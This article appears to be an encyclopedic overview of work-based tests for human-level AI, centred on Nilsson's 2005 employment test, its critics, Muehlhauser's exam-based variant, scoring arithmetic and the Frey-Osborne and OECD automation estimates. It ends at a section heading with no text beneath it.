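# Employment tests and economic criteria for human-level AI before language models

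## Why some researchers wanted to judge machines by the work they can do

Employment tests and economic criteria are proposals for using work to decide whether a machine has reached human-level AI, meaning that it can do what people in general can do. (Most writers use the phrase to mean the same as artificial general intelligence, or AGI.) Some of the tests involve jobs that employers pay for, and others involve an everyday chore such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Most of the proposals date from between 2005 and 2018, before large language models, the programs trained on text that now run chatbots, had shown what they could do. The researchers who made them were unhappy with the older Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation.

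### The Turing test and the complaints against it

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator questions a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, a judge simply has to say whether a hidden partner is a person or a machine. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet this forecast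 even if interrogators identified it in most games.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) compares this reasoning to measuring length. To find out whether something is a metre long, you hold it against an object you already take to be a metre long, and if you can't tell their lengths apart, it is. Testing for intelligence this way is harder because, unlike with length, people don't agree on which property to compare, though Turing settled on conversation.

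By 2005 the Turing test had drawn many complaints, which Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, reviewed in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, an article in the 25th anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*. Cohen credited the test with replacing arguments over definitions with a question about behaviour, and with reminding a field that was splitting into specialisms how broad the human intellect is. But he objected to using it as a test, because no program came close to passing. He told one entrant for the Loebner Prize, a regular competition modelled on Turing's test, his daughter's name and then asked what her name was. The program replied by asking whether she was a big part of his problem. When every program fails that badly, the results can't show which programs are better, and Cohen thought this was why so few researchers tried to pass.

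Failing the Turing test also taught people little. Cohen compared it to a job interview that ends in a form letter, which doesn't tell the applicant what to do differently next time. Blay Whitby had made a similar point in 1996, objecting that the test was all or nothing and gave no idea of what partial success would look like. The test also combines many abilities into one verdict and omits others, such as music or the skilled use of the body. The cognitive scientist Robert French had gone further, arguing that passing would guarantee only a human, culturally shaped kind of intelligence.

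Cohen offered four challenges as better alternatives to Turing's test: robot football, a program that learns language by reading, a machine with the school skills of an eight-year-old, and a program that writes a five-page report on any subject. The last idea came from a news story about a college student who sold term papers to his classmates for up to $25 a page, so it is, in a small way, already a test of paid work. But Cohen's guiding rule was that a machine should first attempt everything, even badly, and only later get good at it. That rule fits poorly with employment, because employers expect workers to be competent at a particular job. In the same issue, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test". Such a test has to set a minimum standard of quality, which Cohen wanted to leave open, but it provides much of what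 he found missing in Turing's test. A machine that can do one job in ten gets a score, and its builders can see from the other nine what to work on.

### Work as a yardstick before 2005

Researchers had loosely measured machines against human work almost since the field began. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men", a phrase quoted by Bolter (1984) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1959 that once a machine could design a better machine, people would no longer need to work. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a forecast, under Minsky's name, that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied making it, and Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy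 Project, a grant-making organisation, found enough plain errors in the article to take the denial seriously. Whoever chose the forecast's examples included skills used in garages and offices as well as reading literature.

The best-known forecast of this kind came from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize. In a 1957 talk, he said that machines would soon handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1960 he framed the forecast in terms of work, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints at length.

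Simon's prediction also circulates with the date 1965, for example in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), probably because of a reprint. In 1960 Simon published *The New Science of Management Decision* and, in a multi-author volume, an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. The blurb of a later conference volume, *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems*, lists both titles among the three essays in Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The later date moves the prediction's deadline from 1980 to 1985.

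People who quote Simon's forecast usually leave out the sentence after it. The forecast begins with "technologically" and the next sentence with "economically". In that second sentence, Simon expected people to keep the work in which their relative advantage over machines was greatest, such as driving earth-moving equipment over rough ground or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI at all. That seems too generous. Relative advantage affects who ends up doing the work, and a person can expect many people to be driving bulldozers in 1980 while also believing that a machine could do it. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do has no such qualification.

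Simon's prediction about what machines would be able to do failed on either date. Not all of his colleagues had shared his confidence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. In Nilsson's account, the field gave up on general problem-solvers during the 1970s because they had proved very hard to build, and turned to "expert systems", programs that apply the rules of one speciality. One of these, R1, worked out the configuration of customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemicals firm DuPont had 100 expert systems running by 1988. When Simon's twenty years were up, computers were doing valuable work in many offices, but none could do every kind of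 work a person can do. Older researchers were nervous about the boom. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.

In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, a study of Simon's essay on the corporation, the economist Richard Langlois (2002) judged that the essay's forecast of how people and machines would divide the work of 1985 had held up remarkably well. Simon was largely right about what firms would use machines for, although his forecast that same year of what machines would be able to do was badly wrong.

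### Some distinctions

A machine's capability is what it could do if someone used it, which can differ from its deployment, or what people actually use it for. A program may be able to book all of a company's travel while the company keeps its travel clerk, because changing over would cost more than the clerk does. RAND's 1959 paper *What have computers to do with management?* makes the general point that as programming problems are solved, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic consequences. Deployment can also run ahead of capability, as when shops install self-service tills that still need an assistant to step in.

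An occupation is a kind of work, a job is one position in it, and a task is one of the activities that make up the job. Receptionist is an occupation, the post at the front desk of a particular dental surgery is a job, and answering the surgery's telephone is a task. Machines have tended to take over work one task at a time. Langlois retells Charles Babbage's story of the French mathematician Prony, who came across Adam Smith on the division of labour and applied it to calculating logarithm tables. Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, suggested that a machine might take over some of this mental work. But Langlois adds that engineers who hand tasks to a machine typically redesign the whole process around it, often radically. A count of the old tasks the machine performs may therefore include tasks that no longer exist in that form.

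A special-purpose system does one kind of work and cannot do another unless someone rebuilds it. R1, for example, could configure computers but could not be taught to answer the telephone. A general system can take on new work without being rebuilt, just as a person who configures computers can learn payroll.

The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. In *What is AGI?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, imagined a "Kludge AI" that bundled together the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most. MIRI concedes that many people are similarly uneven, far above average at a few things and poor at most. But unlike people, MIRI argues, the bundle would not necessarily be able to apply what it had learned in one field to another, or cope with a problem that none of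 its parts was made for. A list of what a system can do today therefore doesn't settle whether it is general. One also has to know how it acquired those abilities and what it would take to add another.

A test for human-level AI can set a necessary condition, which every human-level machine must meet, or a sufficient one, which only a human-level machine can meet. Being able to learn an unfamiliar task from instructions is plausibly necessary, but a machine might manage that and still fall short elsewhere. Chess shows how a supposed sufficient condition can fail. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but those machines could only play chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the Turing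 test was a good sufficient condition but a poor necessary one. He argued that any machine able to pass it could also do indefinitely many other clever things, while a machine that failed it might still do many of them.

### The proposals in order of date

- 2005: Nilsson's employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.
- 2007: Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicts in an interview with *PC World* that nobody will build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.
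- 2012: Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, and colleagues turn the remark into the coffee test. Goertzel also suggests the robot college student test, one of several set in a single role.
- 2010s: expert surveys on "high-level machine intelligence", which define the term by comparison with human workers.
- 2018: OpenAI's charter, with its definition of AGI by economically valuable work.
- 2023: the money-earning test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

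### Four questions to ask of each

Turing's test measures a machine's ability to pass for a person in conversation. The economic proposals may judge a machine by a whole job, one chore, a fraction of all the jobs in a country or a sum of money, and it could do well on one of these and badly on another.

Turing's test needed only an average interrogator as its judge. Work already has judges, including employers, customers and licensing examiners, but they are used to judging people. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that tests for humans assume that whoever takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can tell a plastic bag from a rock, since every adult can, so a machine might earn a licence without having that ability.

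Passing an employment test might show that a machine is human-level, or only that it has met one requirement among many. It might also show less about the machine's usefulness than it seems to. A new technology often transforms the whole process it enters, as Davis says, so a machine's score on a job as humans used to do it can be irrelevant.

A machine could pass a test of this kind without general ability. Newell and his co-authors allowed that there might be a device for playing chess that was extremely effective but as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, though they saw no sign of one. Chess programs turned out to be much like that. MIRI's other example is Google's early self-driving car, which would have looked to an AI researcher of the 1960s like the arrival of human-level AI. Google had first mapped almost every road and car park in the country in great detail, so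 the car had much less to work out for itself than a driver new to the road would.

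## Nilsson's employment test of 2005

Nils Nilsson titled his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He thought his field had largely stopped pursuing that goal. In the slides for a 2008 Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he listed areas where people were using AI's tools, including genomics, aeronautics and business, and then remarked how little work anyone was doing toward human-level AI. He offered the employment test as a goal for such work and a way to measure its progress.

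### How the test works

Nilsson took "human-level" to imply that a machine should be able to do many of the things people do, including their paid jobs. If anyone really achieved human-level AI, he wrote, "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". It follows that if machines can play chess well but can't do most of the work people get paid for, nobody has built human-level AI yet.

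To pass Nilsson's employment test, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, though computing that fraction involves some awkward choices.

The word "acceptably" means that a machine only has to meet a standard that an employer or customer will tolerate, which is usually well below the best that anyone can do. A proofreader who misses an occasional comma keeps her job, so a machine that misses about as many should count as able to do it. The machine also doesn't have to pass for human, as a program does in Turing's game. A kitchen machine can wash plates in a way no person would, as long as they come out clean.

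Nilsson's opening claim makes the ability to do paid work a necessary condition for human-level AI. A replacement for Turing's test also needs something like the converse, that any set of machines able to do the work has human-level intelligence, and this doesn't follow from the opening claim. The best argument for the converse is that paid jobs differ so much from one another that it is hard to imagine a machine doing nearly all of them without some general ability. The strength of that argument depends on which jobs are on the list, and on whether one machine does them all or a different machine does each.

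### The 22 jobs

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a US government website that listed vacancies. His lecture slides describe its catalogue as a list of more than 1,500 jobs, so his sample of 22 covers less than 1.5 per cent of it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that follows emerging technology, reprinted the sample in a post on the test. Nilsson didn't group the jobs, but they sort roughly by what the work mainly consists of:

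- Work with the hands: maid and housekeeping cleaner, dishwasher, roofer's helper, farm, greenhouse or nursery worker, hand packer and packager, engine and other machine assembler, small engine repairer.
- Work with people: receptionist, retail salesperson, home health aide, tour guide and escort, security guard, lodging manager, marriage and family counsellor.
- Work with documents, figures and plans: financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, library assistant, geographer, procurement and sales engineer, meeting and convention planner.

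A dishwasher hardly needs to talk, but has to pick greasy plates and wine glasses out of the same pile, grip each one firmly without breaking it, notice the chipped ones, and keep this up through a busy shift while other people squeeze past. A marriage counsellor hardly uses her hands, but has to listen to two people's accounts of the same quarrel, remember what each of them said a month ago, and decide when to say nothing. A home health aide needs both physical and social skills, since lifting a frail man out of a bath without hurting him takes strength and balance as well as his trust.

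On a generous count, a program without a body could attempt only nine of the 22 jobs: financial examiner, programmer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer, procurement and sales engineer, meeting planner, receptionist, and counsellor if the couple agreed to talk by video. The other 13 require physical presence.

The Foresight Institute's post points out that some of these jobs take years of training and experience, the average person could start others straight away, and most fall somewhere in between. It also notes that cleaning houses already includes the coffee test. An unskilled job could easily be one of the last that a machine learns, because job training only adds to what an adult can already do. Employers don't have to teach dishwashing staff to see plates, because everyone learns to see in infancy. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Nilsson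 repeated a list of goals from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that includes the object recognition of a two-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Computers had neither, and Nilsson expected both to be very hard to achieve.

The jobs in Nilsson's sample are also rather ordinary. They don't include surgeon, judge or novelist, and the closest to research scientist is geographer. Earlier researchers had looked for the core of the intellect in chess, but Nilsson's list implies that ordinary work, such as hotel work, might be just as good a place to look.

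### The 1984 article and the letters that answered it

By 2005 Nilsson had been writing about machines and jobs for two decades. In 1983, while at SRI International, a research institute in California, he spoke on the subject at a conference in Karlsruhe, and the following summer *AI Magazine* published his *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984). In it he asked whether a new class of machines that could perform tasks requiring reasoning, judgement and perception would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment.

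He described two opposing answers. The first was that AI resembles mechanical engineering, electronics and other technologies that have helped to automate work and raise productivity. The second, a stronger hypothesis that Nilsson favoured, was that machines would eventually compete with people across the whole range of human abilities. He reported that many AI scientists expected machines to equal and then surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". The twenty years ended in 2004, the year before he published the employment test, and the fifty years end in 2034.

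Nilsson thought automation depended on the relative cost of people and machines as well as on what machines could do. He made the point again in his 2010 book, where he predicted that the prospect of replacing "more expensive humans" would keep researchers automating human skills. He also borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, who pictured tasks as land beside a rising sea. Tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and tasks that machines do best are underwater. The water rises when machines become smarter or cheaper, so machines can take over a job even when their abilities haven't improved.

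The magazine printed replies from five readers in its Winter 1985 issue, under *Letters to the Editor*. Robert Park of Fairborn, Ohio, had told some friends who were "not into computers" about the fifty-year forecast, and a typical response was that the scientists had been watching too much television. He doubted that a machine would ever master a language just by listening and watching, as every small child does. Nilsson replied that Park hadn't said what would stop a machine from doing this. Nilsson suggested that the technical problems might be too hard, or that Park might believe living things have something a machine can't have, but he wouldn't bet on either barrier.

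Two other letters bear more closely on the later test. Joop Schopman of the University of Utrecht rejected the idea that machines would compete with people in everything, but he still expected enormous unemployment because industrial efficiency was growing faster than people's needs. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after fifty years of great progress in automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s, even though automation had ruined some of them along the way. Employment could collapse without human-level machines if Schopman was right, or grow while machines improved if Drager was, so the number of people in work is a poor guide to what machines can do.

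Drager also asked how often a factory had held a vote on whether to automate. Nilsson replied that workers would be voting in a "rigged election" if the only choices were to automate and lose both job and income, or to keep a dull job. He wanted a third option, in which the extra output paid for an income that didn't depend on work. He told another correspondent, Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida, that the problems were how to distribute income and how people could spend their time rewardingly, not unemployment itself. That attitude helps explain why, twenty years later, he could present the automation of most paid work as a research goal rather than a warning.

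### Able to do the job, whether or not it gets the job

Nilsson's first statement of the employment test includes the words "be able to perform", and later in the article he made explicit that he meant only ability. MIRI's explainer on AGI quotes the later passage, in which Nilsson suggested that one could "finesse" whether anyone had actually automated the jobs and instead test "whether or not we have the capability to automate them".

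Part of Nilsson's reason for testing capability was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips (used on horses that pulled light carriages) did. Whip-makers lost their work because people bought cars, not because machines got better at making whips. Suppose someone in 1900 had put whip-maker on a list of jobs to automate. Counting the jobs that people no longer did would later credit machines with this one. Counting the jobs that machines were doing would mark it as a permanent failure, since nobody had a reason to install a whip-making robot. Neither count would measure what machines could do. A test of capability avoids the problem because the result doesn't depend on whether anybody still wants the whips.

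The amendment also keeps wages out of the score. A warehouse where hand packers earn very little may keep them on even though a machine could pack the boxes, while a warehouse in a richer country buys the machine. The machine should get the same mark in both places. In terms of Hanson's image, Nilsson's test measures how smart the machines are and leaves out how cheap they are. That seems right for his purpose, since a cut in the price of computing isn't in itself a step toward human-level AI.

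Nilsson lost an easy way to look up the answer, because governments count receptionists but not the receptionists whose work a machine could do. If a hotel company lets a machine run one of its hotels and is still paying for it three years later, that is good evidence that the work is acceptable. If no company does so, the machine may be incapable of running a hotel, or it may cost more than a manager, or the owners may not trust it, or the law may forbid it. Someone would have to run a trial to find out. A proper trial of a machine as a lodging manager means letting it run a hotel with real guests for at least a season. A trial of a machine as a marriage counsellor means finding willing couples and waiting to see how they get on. The firms that sell the machines have the most reason to pay for such trials, but little reason to make them hard.

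The word "we" creates another difficulty. Nilsson wrote about whether we have the capability to automate a job, and "we" are the engineers. This could mean that an existing machine can do the job, or only that engineers could build such a machine if somebody paid them. The second reading would allow a high score before anyone had built anything, because it would be enough to work out how to write a program for each job. The rest of the article makes it fairly clear that Nilsson wanted more than this.

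### Teaching one system instead of building thousands

Nilsson argued against pursuing the goal with special-purpose systems. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn and be taught to do any of the thousands of jobs people do. Such a system would start with minimal, although still extensive, built-in capabilities, which would have to include the ability to improve through learning.

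One reason to prefer an educable system is the number of jobs on the list. With a separate program for each job, the last few hundred jobs take about as much building as the first few hundred, and someone has to revise a program every time its job changes. With an educable system, most of the effort comes at the beginning. Nilsson's lecture slides quote Alan Turing making a similar case for the computer. Turing argued that a universal machine can do the work of all the others, so nobody needs "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs", and the office work of programming replaces the engineering of new machines. Nilsson's proposal goes a step further by replacing programming with teaching.

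Adams, Arel and ten colleagues quoted Nilsson's abstract in full in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), a plan for AGI research, and took it as their practical goal. They illustrated the difference between teaching a system and reprogramming it with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson's technology into insurance or a call centre, people would have had to reprogram much of it and score relevant data by hand. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person each time he faced a new sort of task. Their first requirement for a general system is that new tasks should not require reprogramming. They adapted it from an earlier list by John Laird and Robert Wray, whose first requirement was a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues allowed the structure to change, even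 dramatically, provided that the system made the changes itself.

The 2012 paper "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" did not use Nilsson's score. It argued that human intelligence varies so much that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible, and that a broad goal was the best the field could agree on. It based its milestones on the stages of a child's development instead of Nilsson's list of jobs.

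Nilsson preferred general systems, but he didn't think the special-purpose programs of the previous thirty years were a waste of effort, and he had explained why in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). The field had by then moved from general problem-solvers to what he called performance programs, such as the expert systems of the 1980s. He believed that another change was beginning and that researchers would return to general programs, which would use the performance programs as tools, much as people do. An accountant is no worse at her job for using a spreadsheet to add up the columns, because she still knows which figures belong there, notices when a total looks wrong, and can learn next year's tax rules.

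On this view a machine that uses specialised software to do a job isn't cheating. But this makes it harder to say how much the general part must contribute, and critics can object that a large enough bundle of special-purpose programs might pass the employment test with no general part at all. The change Nilsson announced in 1995 was also slow to arrive. In 2008 he was telling students that little work on human-level AI was going on.

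In his 2010 book, Nilsson endorsed Marvin Minsky's 1961 argument that a learning system can't handle very hard problems unless it first works through a graded series of easier ones, each solvable with methods learned from those before. The alternatives were to give the system advanced resources at the start or to imitate evolution's vast search. Nilsson judged that researchers had tried both and had produced smart tools but no human-level AI. He connected Minsky's graded series with Turing's 1950 suggestion to build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. Nilsson was betting on this approach, but he didn't always present it as the most likely to succeed. In the 2008 lecture, it was one of six approaches, and when he came to which would succeed, he answered, "We'll have to wait and see!"

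Someone could score well on the employment test by patiently reprogramming machines, because the fraction of jobs they can do doesn't show how they acquired their skills. A challenge that Nilsson set in 1996, and reprinted in the 2010 book, rules this out for a single job. He asked for a robot to run errands and do odd jobs in an ordinary office building that nobody had adapted for robots. It would have to do any task that people might reasonably expect of it, given its sensors and its means of moving and handling things. After leaving the factory, it could learn from instruction and training but could not be explicitly programmed, and it had to work for a year without going back. Nilsson thought the builders could not foresee everything the occupants would ask for, so the robot would need to plan and learn. At the time of the book, Stanford's STAIR robotics project was working directly toward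 this goal.

The office robot is in some ways a better test of an educable system than the employment test, because it must serve for a year and may not be reprogrammed. But it covers only one job, which someone could give to a robot with limited manual skill by expecting little of it.

### The objection that the test is too difficult

Nilsson wrote that some AI researchers, even some who were striving for human-level AI, might protest that the employment test was "far too difficult" and that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that people already do every one of those jobs.

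Nilsson's reply works well against the people he had in mind. Someone who thinks machines will never be able to clean a hotel room or assemble an engine can't also claim to be on the way to a machine that does what people do. They can pursue a narrower goal, but they should give it a more modest name. The test's difficulty also matters less than the Turing test's did, because a machine can earn partial credit.

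Nilsson was less clear about what share of jobs machines must be able to do to pass. He wrote that human-level machines should be able to do "many" of the things people do, and that "most" paid tasks could be automated. But when he imagined a colleague complaining about having to automate "all" of the jobs, his reply accepted the word. Machines that could do 60 per cent of the jobs on the list would satisfy "most" but fall far short of "all". A critic who thinks the last tenth of the jobs can't be automated could still accept the weaker version.

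### The objection that no person could pass

Nilsson's reply shifts from what one person can do to what humans can do collectively. No single human does all of those jobs, and few could do even half of the 22 to an employer's satisfaction. A machine that passed the employment test could therefore do more jobs than any person who has ever lived, which seems an odd requirement for human-level AI.

Luke Muehlhauser discussed the employment test in a 2013 explainer for MIRI. He gave four possible definitions of AGI in what he considered increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, a robot that earns a university degree, and the employment test. He leaned toward the employment test and proposed developing it by drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, producing a vocational exam for each, and measuring how machines did on the exams. His example was the American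 commercial driver's licence, which has both a written and a driving exam.

Exams would restore some of the outside checking that Nilsson's amendment had removed, since outsiders can verify a pass, and nobody has to let a machine run a hotel to test it. But employers use exams for only some jobs, and examiners would have to invent them for others, such as dishwasher and hand packer. Exams also take ordinary adult abilities for granted, a weakness Ernest Davis warned about. A list of exams would therefore probably overstate a machine's abilities, most of all in jobs that consist mainly of using common sense.

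Muehlhauser admitted that his version was a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He answered that many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all of them if they spent an entire lifetime training for each. An AGI could presumably train itself in all the skills much more quickly, because it would have a near-perfect memory, think faster and never need to sleep.

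Muehlhauser's defence is reasonable, but it changes what is being tested. No one lives long enough to learn every job, but a person can learn almost any one of them. Muehlhauser treats that capacity to learn as what matters, as Nilsson did when he called for educable systems. The defence also works better for some jobs than for others. A perfect memory would get a machine through a paralegal's training quickly, but a marriage counsellor has to wait for the marriage to improve or fail to find out whether her advice was good, and a roofer's helper has to learn on roofs.

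A smaller test would be enough to compare a machine with one person. Testers would draw jobs at random from the list, give the machine roughly the training a human beginner would get, and check whether its work is acceptable. An ordinary adult would succeed at many of these jobs and fail at some, through lack of strength, patience or talent. A machine that succeeded about as often would be at the human level, without having to do all 1,500 jobs. Nilsson and Muehlhauser's test, which uses the whole list, compares a machine with an entire workforce, and a machine could match one capable worker long before it passed. Muehlhauser adopted the employment test only as a working definition, and expected to choose a new one within twenty years, as AGI drew nearer.

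## Measuring the share of jobs a machine can do

Nilsson's score is the fraction of jobs a machine can do. Calculating it requires a list of jobs, a pass mark and a weight for each job. Nilsson left most of these choices open, and each can greatly change the same machine's score.

### Three ways of weighting

Nilsson's sample of jobs includes receptionist, paralegal, computer programmer, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. We will assume, only to illustrate the arithmetic, that a machine can do the first three acceptably and can't do the other two. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of people in each occupation and their median pay, and multiplying the two gives a rough wage bill. The figures below are the Bureau's for 2024, rounded.

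| Occupation | Can the machine do it? (assumed) | People employed | Median yearly pay | Rough wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Yes | 1,000,000 | $37,200 | $37 billion |
| Paralegal | Yes | 376,000 | $61,000 | $23 billion |
| Computer programmer | Yes | 121,000 | $98,700 | $12 billion |
| Home health aide | No | 4,350,000 | $34,900 | $152 billion |
| Marriage and family counsellor | No | 78,000 | $63,800 | $5 billion |

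The machine scores 60 per cent if every occupation counts equally (three out of five), 25 per cent if every worker counts equally (1,497,000 out of 5,925,000), and 31 per cent if every dollar of pay counts equally ($72 billion out of $229 billion).

Home health aides account for most of the difference because they outnumber the other four occupations combined. A robot that could do only their work would score 73 per cent by workers and 66 per cent by wages, but 20 per cent by occupations. This special-purpose robot would beat the more versatile machine on two of the three measures. Counting workers or wages is a sensible way to measure how much of today's work machines could take over, but counting occupations is probably a better way to measure how general a machine is, since each occupation is another kind of work it has learned.

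But a count of occupations depends on how statisticians divide up the work. The Bureau's figure for home health aides also includes personal care aides, who do similar but less medical work. If the Bureau listed the two separately, there would be six occupations and the machine's score would drop from 60 to 50 per cent.

### A job with nine of its ten tasks automated

Suppose a receptionist's job consists of ten tasks. A machine can do nine of them, including answering the telephone and keeping the appointments book, but it can't walk visitors upstairs. If only whole jobs count, the machine scores 0. If all tasks count equally, it scores 0.9. If tasks count in proportion to the working time they take, and walking visitors upstairs takes two days of a five-day week, it scores 0.6.

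Suppose every job in the country consisted of ten equally weighted tasks and machines could do nine of them. The national score would be zero under the whole-job rule, which counts only jobs that machines can do completely, and 90 per cent under the task rule, which counts the share of tasks they can do. The whole-job rule is closer to Nilsson's question, which was whether machines could do the jobs, but it is a poor guide to progress because the score would stay at zero until engineers automated the tenth task, then jump to 100 per cent. The score under the task rule would rise with each automated task, but it could reach 90 per cent without a machine being able to do any whole job.

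Definitions also differ on how well the machine must do the work. Nilsson asked only that it be acceptable. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, suggests a higher bar, defining human-level performance on a task as whatever level would lead employers to stop paying people to do it. The post also argues that a machine should be compared with someone who does the task for a living, who will usually be better at it than the average adult. This standard is appealing because nobody can meet it with a clever demonstration. However, the post concedes that the obvious way to apply it, by counting displaced workers, would not confirm that a machine had met the standard until long afterward.

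### Two estimates from the 2010s

The best-known estimate of the share of jobs open to automation comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. They matched O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, with employment figures for 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they were confident that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data.

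They then trained a statistical classifier on those 70 judgements, using nine O*NET ratings of abilities and conditions they expected to limit automation, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The classifier estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne called those above 0.7 high risk. These occupations accounted for 47 per cent of US employment.

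For the five occupations in the table above, the probabilities were 0.96 for receptionists, 0.94 for paralegals, 0.48 for programmers, 0.39 for home health aides and 0.01 for marriage and family therapists. Only the first two pass the 0.7 mark, so the score would be 40 per cent by occupations and 23 per cent by workers. Frey and Osborne thought that occupations above this mark could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but they didn't estimate how many jobs would disappear. Many readers still took the 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment.

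Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn reached a much lower figure in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They objected to treating everyone in an occupation as if they did the same work, so they used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do in their jobs. They linked Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents, estimated how the probability varied with the tasks reported, and used the result to predict a probability for each worker in 21 countries. Only 9 per cent of jobs had a probability above 0.7, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries.

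An occupation can look routine in a database even though most people in it spend part of the day on tasks that the database understates. For example, Frey and Osborne gave retail salespersons a 0.92 probability of computerisation, but only 4 per cent of those in the survey did neither group work nor face-to-face work with others. For bookkeeping clerks, the probability was 0.98 and the share who did neither was 24 per cent.

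The gap comes mainly from whether the probability is assigned to an occupation or to a worker. If an occupation of 100,000 people gets 0.9, all 100,000 are at high risk. If each person gets a probability based on their own tasks, the values might range from 0.4 to 0.8, and only a minority would be above the high-risk line. The strictness of the rules doesn't explain the gap, because Frey and Osborne got the larger number even though their experts had to believe that a machine could do every task, which is about as strict as a rule can be.

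Part of the gap comes from the cut-off, because any method that pulls estimates toward the middle leaves fewer jobs above 0.7. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2018 with more detailed occupation codes and got 14 per cent. I wouldn't treat the lower figures as independent evidence about machines, since both studies relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements about 70 occupations.

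### The list keeps changing

Nilsson took his jobs from America's Job Bank, which closed in 2007, so anyone who wanted to run his test today would need a new list. The work people do also changes a lot over a few decades. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers. They estimated that about 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in job titles that had entered the index after 1940. They had to estimate the share because census tables count people by broad occupation, not by title. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "conference planner" in 1990, so some of the ordinary jobs in Nilsson's sample were fairly recent.

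Machines that could do every kind of work on a list drawn up in 1940 would score 100 per cent, but the list would leave out most of the work people were doing in 2018. Updating the list avoids this but makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose machines can do 60 of the 100 occupations on a list. Ten of those 60 then disappear because machines do them so cheaply, and the people who did them move into ten new occupations that machines can't do. The score falls to 50 per cent although the machines are as good as before. If people keep moving to whatever machines can't yet do, the score on an updated list may never reach 100.

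Nilsson's preference for educable systems avoids this problem, because the test is then how readily a system learns a newly added occupation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Remote Labor Index*. The electronic calculator replaced human calculators, but it couldn't do those workers' next jobs because it lacked their general abilities. The researchers think that an AI able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of those abilities and could automate new jobs as they appeared. This argument depends on the AI not having simply been tuned to existing work. The best check would be to test it on occupations that didn't exist when its developers built it.

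### Asking experts about licensing exams

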